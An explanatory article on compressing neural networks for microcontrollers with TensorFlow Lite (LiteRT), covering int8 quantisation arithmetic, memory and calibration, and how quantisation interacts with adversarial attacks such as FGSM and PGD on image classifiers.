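# Compressing neural networks for microcontrollers with TensorFlow Lite, and what quantisation does to adversarial robustness

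## Small devices, converted models and adversarial inputs

LiteRT, which Google called TensorFlow Lite until 2024, runs trained neural networks on phones, embedded boards and microcontrollers. A converter turns the trained network into a compact file, and a runtime on the device executes that file. For the smallest chips, conversion usually includes quantisation, which rounds the network's 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32) to a coarser format, most often 8-bit integers (int8). The int8 network takes about a quarter of the space and gives slightly different outputs. Rounding may also change how the network responds to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

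### What a microcontroller offers

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, of the kind found in household appliances and industrial sensors. David, Duke and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, report that one typically costs less than a few dollars and can draw as little as a few milliwatts. A microcontroller has two kinds of memory. Flash keeps its contents when the power is off and holds the program and the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training. SRAM is working memory and holds the activations, which are the results each layer passes to the next. A large microcontroller has a few megabytes of flash and at most one megabyte of SRAM, while a small one has a few hundred kilobytes or less in total.

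A float32 number takes four bytes, so a network with one million weights needs 4 MB. David and colleagues ran their tests on a SparkFun Edge board with 1 MB of flash and 0.38 MB of SRAM. The float32 weights would need four times the board's flash, and even the int8 weights would fill it, leaving no room for the program. SRAM is also limited. A 96×96 colour image has 27,648 values, and a first layer that produces eight 48×48 maps adds another 18,432. Both have to be in memory at once, which takes 180 KB in float32 and 45 KB in int8.

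Speed is the other difficulty. Many microcontrollers have no floating-point hardware, so software must imitate each float32 multiplication with several integer instructions. Integer networks don't need this, and on Arm chips they can use instructions that process several small numbers at once. On the SparkFun board, an int8 network that detects people in images took 19.0 million clock cycles with plain code and 4.9 million with Arm's optimised library. At the board's 96 MHz, that is about 0.2 and 0.05 seconds per image.

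*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) describes the typical target microcontroller as having a single core and no memory management unit, which rules out Unix-like operating systems. There is often no file system, and a program may not be able to request more memory while it runs.

### The .tflite file and its interpreter

The converter writes a .tflite file in the FlatBuffers format, a binary layout that a program can read in place without unpacking it first. The file holds the weights and a list of the network's operations in the order they must run. The interpreter, a small program on the device, goes through the list and calls the matching function for each operation.

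On a microcontroller without a file system, the developer converts the .tflite file into a C byte array and compiles it into the firmware, which stores the model in flash. The developer also sets aside a fixed block of SRAM, called the arena. When the device starts, the interpreter assigns each activation a place in the arena, reusing the space of activations that no later operation needs. It allocates no memory after that. The interpreter takes less than 2 KB, and Google says the core runtime takes 16 KB on an Arm Cortex-M3. David and colleagues found that interpretation added less than 0.1% to the running time of the person detector, and 3 to 4% to that of a much smaller network that listens for "OK Google".

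The alternative to an interpreter is to generate machine code with the network built in. David and colleagues preferred to keep the model as separate data so that a developer could update it without replacing the whole program. Separate data in a documented format is also easier for an outsider to find and read.

A developer can quantise at two points. Post-training quantisation (PTQ) converts a finished model without retraining it. Quantisation-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training, so the weights adapt to it.

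Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in 2024, but research papers often keep the old name. Google said it made the change because the runtime had come to accept models from PyTorch, JAX and Keras as well as TensorFlow (*TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT*, 2024). The .tflite format stayed the same. TensorFlow (2025) announced in August that development would move out of the TensorFlow code and into a separate LiteRT repository. *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) then presented a second programming interface, for graphics and neural processors, alongside the old interpreter. Existing TensorFlow Lite packages still work, but Google now adds new features only to LiteRT. The microcontroller version, which most papers call TensorFlow Lite Micro or TFLite Micro, is now LiteRT for Microcontrollers.

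### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Adversarial examples surprised researchers because such small changes to an input could make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that a large image classifier gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about one step of its 8-bit encoding.

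Their explanation is that a network adds up many small effects. Suppose one unit multiplies each of 27,648 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01 and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by about 8.7. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about 0.05.

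To study such changes, researchers set a limit on them. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and a norm is the rule for measuring it. Two norms dominate the literature:

L∞: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Here x is the original input and x′ the altered one. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, so an attacker can make a few large changes instead of many small ones. In a colour image of 32×32 pixels, a shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has an L2 length of about 1.74. Within that same length, the attacker could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

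Neither norm matches human sight well. *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) gives the example of rotation, which can produce a very large distance even when a person hardly notices the difference. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that norm budgets fit real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test against and because a network that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A network that withstands attacks within the budget may still fail against such an attacker.

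Most studies report adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, but only 30 after an attack within the budget, its adversarial accuracy is 30%. A stronger attack might have left only 5 correct, so the measured figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack. Some studies instead report how far an input has to move, on average, before the predicted label changes.

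### FGSM and PGD

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

L is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of that effect, and each value then moves by the full budget. The attack takes one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed, which makes it a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do.

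Its weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard stronger attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Under the L∞ norm, the projection clips each value. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can fall again, as far as 92.

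PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful testers repeat it from several. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they tested ordinary float32 networks. Quantisation adds rounding, and a rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose a perturbation.

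### What the attacker knows

Costa and Pinto, whose experiments use the TFLite Micro form of quantisation, distinguish three types of attacker by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its architecture, weights and the constants that define the integer grid. A gray-box attacker sees only the probability the model assigns to each class, and a black-box attacker sees only the class it chooses. Gray-box and black-box attackers don't have gradients, so they have to send in many slightly different inputs and work from the responses.

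Other sources define black-box and gray-box attacks differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks that use output scores as black-box and reserves gray-box for other kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. The attackers in two papers that both report "black-box" results may therefore have had quite different information.

An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target can also use a transfer attack. They run FGSM or PGD on a surrogate, which is their own model for a similar task, and feed the resulting inputs to the target. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. For an int8 model, the obvious surrogate is the float32 network it was converted from, which Costa and Pinto use.

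Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except easily replaced secrets such as a key. Cryptographers have long followed this principle, and shipping a model inside a product is a practical reason to adopt it.

### Chosen inputs and natural ones

Devices also encounter difficult inputs that nobody designed. Fog or a dirty lens can corrupt an image, a new camera or a different season can shift the data away from the training set, and an object may belong to none of the classes the network was trained to recognise. These inputs are all called "out-of-distribution", and they need a different kind of test from adversarial inputs. For example, a tester can estimate the error rate on foggy images by collecting some and counting the errors.

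Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker searches for that failure directly. Training with random noise gives little protection against such attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits with random noise as large as the attacker's changes, and FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

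Resistance to adversarial attacks does not guarantee that a network will work well in fog. If no perturbation within 8/255 can fool a network on some image, then random noise within that limit can't either, but fog changes pixel values by much more.

### Reaching a real device

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI models in mobile apps, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control the input from those who access the stored model and those who observe or interfere with its execution. Only the first kind needs no access to the device's internals. Such an attacker can put an altered object in front of the camera. NIST cites attacks that fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. These changes have to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting, so they tend to be plainly visible and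 far outside a budget of 8/255.

Tampering with the sensor, or injecting a false signal downstream of it, could bring an attacker closer to the pixel-by-pixel control that the norms assume. Costa and Pinto mention sensor tampering but, like most of the literature, test only digital changes.

Copying the model helps with either approach, and on phones it is often easy. Anyone can unpack an Android app with free tools, and searching for files ending in .tflite or .lite finds many of the models. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) collected 62,822 image-related apps from Google Play, identified 101 that used TensorFlow Lite, and extracted 267 models from them. Encryption offers limited protection. According to the summary in *NeuroDeX* (2025), *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all, and that models could still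 be extracted from 66% of those that did.

An attacker who copies a .tflite file cannot immediately run a white-box attack on the model, because the TensorFlow Lite runtime computes outputs but not gradients. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) describes a tool that converts such files into models that support gradients. The tool succeeded on 92.6% of 244 models.

These numbers come from phone apps. Copying a model from a microcontroller means reading the chip's flash or obtaining a firmware update, and a manufacturer can make both harder. Known attackers also don't always use gradients. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Gradient attacks are useful as a test mainly because they can find failures that simpler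 methods miss.

Adversarial robustness is easiest to test on the float32 network, where gradients are available and the tools are mature. But the device runs the int8 network. Rounding every weight and activation slightly shifts the boundaries between classes, so the converted model may not fail on the same inputs as the model the developer tested.

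## How eight-bit quantisation works

An int8 number is one of the 256 integers from −128 to 127. The converter gives each array of real numbers in the network a grid of 256 evenly spaced values and rounds each number to the nearest value on that grid. TensorFlow Lite adopted the scheme from *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017), which used unsigned integers from 0 to 255 and one grid per array. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* now requires signed integers and allows several grids within one array of weights.

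### Scale and zero-point

Two constants define a grid:

real value = (integer − Z) × S

The scale S is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the zero-point Z is the integer that stands for real zero. To quantise a real number x, the program computes

q = clamp( round(x / S) + Z, −128, 127 )

where the clamp replaces anything below −128 with −128 and anything above 127 with 127.

Suppose a layer's activations lie between −1 and 2. The 255 steps cover a distance of 3, so S is 3/255, or about 0.0118. Real zero is 85 steps above the bottom of the range, so Z is −128 + 85 = −43.

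The real value zero must map exactly to an integer because convolutions pad the edges of an image with zeros. *Building a quantization paradigm from first principles*, from Google's 8-bit matrix multiplication library gemmlowp, explains that a slightly wrong padding value would add the same error at every padded position and bias the result.

This requirement means that a range that does not include zero has to be extended to reach it, which makes the steps larger. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, gives the example of values between 2.1 and 3.5, which need a grid from 0 to 3.5 with steps 2.5 times as large. The zero-point must also be an integer, which can shift the whole grid. TensorFlow lists the errors in a quantised MobileNetV3, a small image classifier that first rescales pixel values to between −1 and 1. With 255 steps over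 that range, zero would fall halfway between two integers. The converter chose −1 as the zero-point, so all 150,528 rescaled values were off by half a step.

### Different grids for weights and activations

LiteRT quantises weights symmetrically, so their zero-point is always 0, and it uses only the integers from −127 to 127. In a convolution, each output channel (one of the maps the layer produces) has its own scale for the weights that produce it.

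Each activation array has one scale and one zero-point, which can be any int8 value. This suits layers that end in ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If such a layer's activations run from 0 to 1.5, a symmetric grid would leave its negative integers unused and have steps of 1.5/127. With a zero-point of −128, all 256 integers are available and the steps shrink to 1.5/255.

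Separate weight scales matter because channels in the same layer can have very different weight ranges. Jacob and colleagues found ranges that differed by a factor of more than 100. If the largest weight in a layer is 1 and one channel's weights all lie within ±0.01, a shared step of 1/127 rounds every weight in that channel to −1/127, 0 or 1/127. With its own scale, the channel can use all 255 available values instead of three.

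Krishnamoorthi measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly after post-training quantisation of weights and activations.

| Network | float32 | One weight scale per layer, asymmetric | One weight scale per channel, symmetric | One weight scale per channel, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 70.9% | 0.1% | 59.1% | 70.3% |
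| MobileNet v2 | 71.9% | 0.1% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 75.2% | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.1% |

With one scale per layer, both MobileNets did no better than guessing. Krishnamoorthi blames batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each channel. The converter multiplies the scaling factors into the weights, which can leave some channels with much larger weights than others. LiteRT uses the symmetric per-channel scheme, which lowered MobileNet v1's accuracy by almost 12 percentage points but was about as good as the asymmetric version for the other two networks. When Krishnamoorthi quantised only the activations, MobileNet v1 still reached 70.8% accuracy, so nearly all of its loss came from quantising the weights.

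*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to deal with uneven channels, which is to multiply a channel's weights by a positive factor and divide the matching weights in the next layer by the same factor. With ReLU between the layers, the network's output stays the same. Using a single scale per layer, MobileNetV2 reached 70.9% accuracy after this rescaling and a related adjustment to the biases, compared with 0.1% without them. Per-channel scales gave 70.7%.

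Activations can't easily have a scale per channel. Each output sums products from all the input channels, and if the channels had different scales, the device would have to rescale the products before adding them.

### Why the weight zero-point is 0

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If both had zero-points, the integer version of this sum would be

Σ (qₓ − Zₓ)(q_w − Z_w) = Σ qₓq_w − Z_w Σ qₓ − Zₓ Σ q_w + N·Zₓ·Z_w

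where qₓ and q_w are the stored integers and N is the number of inputs. The device has to compute Σ qₓq_w in any case. The two terms on the far right depend only on weights and zero-points, which are fixed at conversion, so a program can work them out in advance and add them to the bias. But Z_w Σ qₓ requires a new sum for every input. Setting Z_w to 0 removes it.

How much work this saves depends on the layer. For multiplying two N×N matrices, Jacob and colleagues count about 2N³ operations for the main products and 2N² additions for all the zero-point sums, which is around 1% extra for N = 100. The saving is larger in the depthwise convolutions that MobileNets use to reduce computation. Each filter reads a single channel and often has only nine weights, so summing the nine inputs adds noticeable work, and no other filter can share the result.

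### One neuron in integers

Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.60 and 0.20, weights 0.50 and −0.80, and a bias of 0.10, and its layer has outputs between 0 and 1.5. The exact answer is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.20 × (−0.80) + 0.10 = 0.2400. The input grid has a scale of 1/255 and a zero-point of −128. The weight scale is 0.80/127 because the largest absolute weight is 0.80.

| Quantity | Real value | Stored integer | Value after rounding |
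|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.60 | 25 | 0.6000 |
| Second input | 0.20 | −77 | 0.2000 |
| First weight | 0.50 | 79 | 0.4976 |
| Second weight | −0.80 | −127 | −0.8000 |
| Bias | 0.10 | 4,048 | 0.1000 |

TensorFlow's *fully_connected.h* (2019), the reference code for this type of layer, subtracts the zero-point from each input, multiplies by the weights and adds the bias:

79 × (25 + 128) − 127 × (−77 + 128) + 4,048 = 12,087 − 6,477 + 4,048 = 9,658

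Faster code can compute the zero-point correction in advance. Here the correction is 128 × (79 − 127) = −6,144, and adding it to the bias gives −2,096. The device then computes 79 × 25 + 127 × 77 − 2,096 = 9,658, the same result as before.

The running total, called the accumulator, is a 32-bit integer. One product can be as large as 127 × 255 = 32,385, so a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767, could overflow on the second product. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of about 66,000 products that large.

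The bias is a 32-bit integer too, and its scale is the product of the input and weight scales so that the device can add it directly. Jacob and colleagues note that the extra precision also matters because a convolution adds the same bias to many outputs, so an error in it would shift them all in the same direction.

Each unit of the accumulator is worth (1/255) × (0.80/127), or about 0.0000247, so 9,658 stands for 0.2386. The next layer expects int8 values on the output grid, whose scale is 1.5/255. To convert, the device multiplies the accumulator by

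M = (input scale × weight scale) / output scale ≈ 0.0042

This gives 40.56, which rounds to 41 steps. The output's zero-point is −128, so the device stores −87, which represents 41 × 1.5/255, or 0.2412. Rounding the first weight lowered the result by 0.0014, and rounding the output raised it by 0.0026. These two main errors partly cancel, leaving a final error of 0.0012.

M is a fraction, and the device may have no floating-point hardware, so the converter writes M as M₀ × 2⁻ⁿ, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1. Here M₀ is about 0.5375 and n is 7. The device stores M₀ as a large integer, multiplies by it, and shifts the result to the right, which divides it by a power of two. Jacob and colleagues found that Arm's rounding shift rounds ties upward, turning −12/8 into −1, whereas their scheme rounds ties away from zero, giving −2. This upward bias significantly reduced accuracy, so they added instructions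 to correct it.

Finally, the device clamps the result to the range −128 to 127. With inputs of 0 and 1, the exact result is −0.70, which is 119 steps below zero. The output grid has no steps for real values below 0, so the device stores −128, which represents 0. ReLU would also have given 0, so this layer needs no separate ReLU operation. Clamping also prevents wraparound, in which a number just above 127 would become a large negative one.

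The weights leave out −128 for speed. The product of −128 and −128 is 16,384, and the sum of two such products is too large for a signed 16-bit integer. Without −128 among the weights, no product is larger than 16,256, so an Arm processor can add two of them in a 16-bit register before moving the sum to the 32-bit accumulator.

Chip makers may implement these steps slightly differently, so two devices can produce slightly different outputs from the same .tflite file. Google accepts small deviations and plans tests with a tolerance for each operation.

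### Rounding error and clipping error

A number within the range of the grid is at most half a step from the nearest grid point, so rounding can't change it by more than S/2. For the neuron's output, that limit is 0.0029. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −S/2 and S/2, their standard deviation is S/√12, or about 0.29 of a step. In the MobileNetV3 listing, the first array has a scale of 0.00784. Its largest rounding error is exactly half that, and the standard deviation of its errors is 0.0022, close to the predicted 0.0023.

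The half-step limit applies to a single rounding. A layer's output also carries errors from its rounded weights, so its error can exceed half a step. In the listing, the largest error is 0.72 of a step in the first convolution and 1.42 steps in the first depthwise convolution.

Clipping error has no such limit. A number outside the range moves to the nearest end of the grid, however far away it was. In the neuron's layer, an activation of 2.1 becomes 1.5, an error of 102 steps, and an activation of 15 becomes 1.5 as well. *Pruning vs Quantization* (2023) writes the expected squared error of a quantised weight as a sum of the two kinds, and the same formula works for activations:

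E[(x − x̂)²] = ∫ inside the range (x − x̂)² p(x) dx + ∫ outside the range (x − e)² p(x) dx

Here x̂ is the quantised value, p(x) is the probability density of x, and e is the nearer end of the grid. The rounding term is at most S²/4. The clipping term's integral extends to infinity, so the term depends on how often extreme values occur and how extreme they are.

No weights are clipped if the largest one sets the scale. The converter doesn't know the full range of the activations, so it estimates the range from a calibration set. Google's *Post-training quantization* suggests using 100 to 500 samples. Later inputs may produce activations larger than the estimated range allows, and these are clipped.

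A wider range reduces clipping but makes the steps larger. If the calibration set contained one activation of 15 and the converter widened the range to include it, every step would be ten times as large. The neuron's output would then be four steps, or 0.2353, with an error four times as large as before.

Eight bits usually provide enough grid points to cover the full range of values and keep the rounding error small. Nagel and colleagues quantised only the activations of MobileNetV2 and compared a grid that covered the full range with one chosen to minimise the squared error. At eight bits, accuracy was 71.0% with the full-range grid and 71.4% with the other. At four bits, which allow only 16 grid points, it fell to 0.5% and 13.6% respectively.

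### Class probabilities in steps of 1/256

A classifier usually ends with softmax, a function that turns the last layer's outputs into probabilities. The specification fixes softmax's output at a scale of 1/256 and a zero-point of −128, so an int8 model can output only multiples of 1/256, from 0 to 255/256 (about 0.996). It can't output a probability of 1, and anything below 1/512 rounds to 0. The probabilities also may not add up to 1. For example, three equally likely classes each get 85/256, for a total of about 0.996.

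The gaps between possible scores can be larger than 1/256, because the inputs to softmax are also int8. Suppose a two-class model has a softmax input scale of 0.1. If the two inputs are equal, each class gets 0.5. The smallest nonzero difference between them is 0.1, which gives the likelier class a probability of 0.525, six grid steps higher. Exact ties are therefore more common than in float32, and when one occurs, the predicted label depends on how the surrounding program breaks it. An attacker who makes small changes to an input will often see no change in the scores.

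### Fake quantisation

Quantisation-aware training simulates int8 rounding with an operation called fake quantisation, which quantises a number and immediately converts it back:

x̂ = S × ( clamp( round(x / S) + Z, −128, 127 ) − Z )

The result is a float32 number that lies on the int8 grid. For the neuron above, fake quantisation turns the weight 0.50 into 0.4976. The sum is then 0.2386 and the output 0.2412, as in the integer calculation.

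Jacob and colleagues apply the operation to the weights before each layer uses them, and to activations wherever the device would store them as int8. They leave biases alone because the 32-bit grid is so fine. Activation ranges change as the network learns, so the training program keeps a moving average of the smallest and largest values. Jacob and colleagues also found it useful to switch off activation quantisation for the first 50,000 to 2 million training steps, until the ranges had settled.

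Researchers use the same simulation to estimate int8 accuracy without a device, and Krishnamoorthi's results above come from it. Nagel and colleagues warn that it can differ from real hardware. For example, adding two arrays with different scales is hard to simulate accurately.

### The straight-through estimator

Rounding has a zero gradient, which hinders training as well as attacks. In the example, every weight between about 0.4945 and 0.5008 rounds to 79, so a tiny change to a weight of 0.50 does not affect the output.

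The straight-through estimator ignores the rounding when it computes gradients:

∂x̂/∂x = 1 if x is inside the grid's range, and 0 if it is outside

The forward calculation still rounds, but the training program also keeps a float32 copy of every weight and applies the updates to that copy. Suppose each update raises a weight of 0.50 by 0.0006. After one update the weight is 0.5006, which still rounds to 79, but after two it is 0.5012, which rounds to 80 and changes the network's output. If the program stored only the rounded weight, each small update would be lost to rounding.

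In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They studied units that output only 0 or 1, and called the estimator clearly biased. According to *StableQAT* (2026), the mismatch between the estimated gradient and the rounding function makes training noisy and unstable, especially at very low bit widths.

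Researchers only partly understand why such a crude rule works. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, start from the observation that a trained network sits in a flat region of low loss, around which the loss rises steeply. Rounding to a coarse grid can move the weights out of the flat region. The estimator takes its gradient at the rounded weights, where the loss is steep, so the updates push the float32 weights away from the steep part. Ordinary training takes its gradient at the unrounded weights, which are still in the flat region, so it doesn't correct the rounded ones. Li and colleagues prove that the rounded weights return to the flat region in a finite number of steps, but only under assumptions about the shape of the loss and the grid. They tested those assumptions on real networks along just a few directions.

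Training can also avoid the estimator by replacing rounding with random noise about one step wide. This gives exact gradients, but *Starting Positions Matter* (2025) notes that it is often very slow and doubles the memory needed.

Retraining recovers less accuracy at eight bits than at four, because conversion loses less. Krishnamoorthi reports that post-training quantisation to eight bits with per-channel weight scales came within 2% of float32 accuracy for a wide range of networks, and that quantisation-aware training narrowed the gap to 1%. The 2% figure excludes the symmetric scheme on MobileNet v1, which lost far more. Nagel and colleagues report that a MobileNetV2 with four-bit weights and activations scored 0.7% after simple conversion and 66.3% after quantisation-aware training.

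An attacker can use the same estimator to compute the gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights. The gradient then passes through every rounding step as if the step weren't there, so FGSM and PGD can use it to perturb the input. The gradient through any clipped activation is still zero.

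## Choosing and running the conversion

A developer can estimate whether a network will fit on a microcontroller before training it, because its layer sizes determine most of the memory it needs.

### The memory budget

*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) describes a suite of four benchmark tasks for neural networks on small chips, each with a reference model. The image classifier is a small ResNet, a network whose blocks add their input to their output, and it sorts 32×32 colour images into ten classes.

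Each int8 weight takes one byte of flash. The .tflite file also holds biases, scales and the list of operations, so it is larger than the weights alone. The suite's keyword-spotting model has 38,600 parameters and a 52.5 KB file. The image classifier's file is 96 KB.

SRAM has to hold all the activations the network needs at any one time. The ResNet's first layer produces a 32×32×16 array, which takes 16,384 bytes in int8 and 65,536 in float32. Memory use peaks in the first block, where a convolution reads one array of this size and writes another while the block's input stays in memory to be added to the result. The three arrays take 49,152 bytes in int8 and 196,608 in float32, so only the int8 version fits on a chip with 128 KB of SRAM.

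According to David and colleagues, the interpreter lays out the arena by first listing every temporary array with its size and when it must be in memory. It then sorts the list from largest to smallest and puts each array in the first gap that is big enough. This usually gives a compact layout, though not always the best one. A developer can also plan the layout on a PC and store it in the model file.

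The arena also holds data that the interpreter needs for as long as it runs. Temporary arrays fill the arena from one end and this permanent data from the other, and if they meet, the arena is too small. For the person detector on the SparkFun Edge board, David and colleagues measured 55.3 kB of temporary and 26.5 kB of permanent data, so a budget that counted only activations would have left out about a third of the total. Several models that never run at the same time can share one arena, which then needs room for the largest model's temporary arrays and every model's permanent data.

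The rest of the firmware needs memory too. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from 2022 of an 18.7 KB speech model on an STM32L476RG, a chip with 1 MB of flash and 128 KB of SRAM.

| Software on the STM32L476RG | SRAM | Program size | Time per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain C code | 6.6 KB | 37 KB | 488.3 ms |
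| C code with Arm's optimised library | 4.1 KB | 28 KB | 46.2 ms |
| The same, on the Mbed operating system | 8.1 KB | 83 KB | 47.5 ms |
| The same, with TFLite Micro | 11.8 KB | 99 KB | 48.9 ms |

Zhang and colleagues report that TFLite Micro adds around 3% to time, energy and memory use. Their measurements support that figure only for time, since SRAM use rose by 46%, although this was less than 4 KB. The operating system, Mbed, added far more to the program than TFLite Micro did. Removing the unused parts of Mbed brought the 83 KB down to 53 KB.

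### An unquantised baseline

Google recommends converting the model without quantisation first. This shows whether the converter supports all the network's operations and gives a baseline for diagnosing later errors. If the float32 .tflite file gives correct answers and the int8 file does not, quantisation is the likely cause. If both are wrong, the developer should check the conversion itself or how the program prepares its inputs.

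### Five quantisation modes

The converter offers five modes. The Edge TPU in the table is Google's accelerator for integer models.

| Mode | Weights | Activations | Documented gain over float32 | Hardware | A 32×32×16 activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic range | int8 | float32 in memory, 8-bit during calculation | 4× smaller, 2–3× faster | CPU | 65,536 bytes |
| Float16 | float16 | float32 on a CPU | 2× smaller, faster on a GPU | CPU, GPU | 65,536 bytes on a CPU |
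| Full integer with float fallback | int8 where possible | int8 where possible | up to 4× smaller, 3× faster or more | CPU | 16,384 bytes where int8 |
| Integer only | int8 | int8 | 4× smaller, 3× faster or more | CPU, Edge TPU, microcontrollers | 16,384 bytes |
| 16-bit activations with 8-bit weights | int8 | int16 | 3–4× smaller, slower than int8 | CPU | 32,768 bytes |

Google does not name the devices or models behind its speed figures, so they are only a rough guide.

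Dynamic range quantisation is the easiest option because it needs no calibration set. The runtime measures each activation array as it arrives, rounds it to 8 bits, calculates in integers and converts the result back to floating point. The model file shrinks, but the activations still take four bytes per value in SRAM.

Float16 stores each weight in two bytes. Some GPUs can calculate in float16 directly, but a CPU expands the weights to float32 first, so it gains little speed. Neither mode suits a microcontroller that is short of SRAM and has no floating-point hardware.

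Full integer quantisation fixes the grids for activations in advance. By default, the converter leaves an operation in float32 if it has no integer version, and keeps the model's inputs and outputs in float32. To produce an integer-only model, the usual choice for microcontrollers, the developer restricts the converter to int8 operations and sets the input and output types to int8. The converter then stops with an error if any operation would have to stay in floating point.

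The last mode keeps int8 weights but stores activations as 16-bit integers and biases as 64-bit ones. Google suggests it for tasks such as noise cancelling and super-resolution, where 8-bit activations lose too much detail. In a tutorial, Google (2024) uses it to shrink a digit classifier's file to about a third of its original size without changing the classifier's accuracy. In this mode, the ResNet's peak SRAM use would double to 98,304 bytes. The mode is experimental and has few optimised routines, and Google warns that it could run more slowly than float32. According to the tutorial, integer-only accelerators can run these models, but according to Google's main guide, the mode is incompatible with the existing accelerated backends.

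### The calibration set

To estimate the activation ranges, the converter runs the float32 network on the calibration set and records the smallest and largest value in each activation array. Those two values determine the array's scale and zero-point. Google recommends 100 to 500 samples, which can come from the training or validation data.

Google's guide also shows how to calibrate with random numbers, but only for testing. The example code for Google's newer *AI Edge Quantizer* also uses random numbers, which are labelled as representative data in a comment. A developer who copies this code without replacing the data may get a model that runs normally but has the wrong ranges.

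Suppose a filter in the first layer averages the 27 values in a 3×3 patch of a colour image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In random noise, high and low values mostly cancel, so the average stays near 0.5 and would rarely exceed 0.75 even in a hundred small images, and the grid would end at about 0.75. A white wall has an average of 1 and a light grey one perhaps 0.8, but the device would clip both to 0.75 and the difference between them would be lost.

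Real images can cause the same problem if they leave out conditions the device will encounter. A network calibrated only on dim indoor scenes may clip activations in sunlight. Scaling errors do more damage. If a network expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and the calibration images use 0 to 255, the quantised input has a step of 1, so every pixel on the device rounds to 0 or 1.

With suitable data, the exact choice of samples may matter little. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, quantised networks that sort photographs into six kinds of scene. Six calibration sets, which differed in size and class balance, gave results within 0.6 images of one another on a test set of 300. Retraining the network made a larger difference. Of the networks from five training runs, three lost 5, 7 and 9 correct answers when quantised, one lost none and one gained one. Yadav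 drew the calibration images from the network's training photographs, so the experiment did not test random or badly chosen data.

### Why a converted model may not fit or run

Some faults appear during conversion. In 2020, David and colleagues counted more than 1,400 operations in TensorFlow and about 130 in TensorFlow Lite. TFLite Micro supports only some of TensorFlow Lite's operations. An operation may also work in float32 but not in int8, or only with certain settings. Developers often discover these problems after training the model. Converting an untrained copy of the network would reveal many of them earlier.

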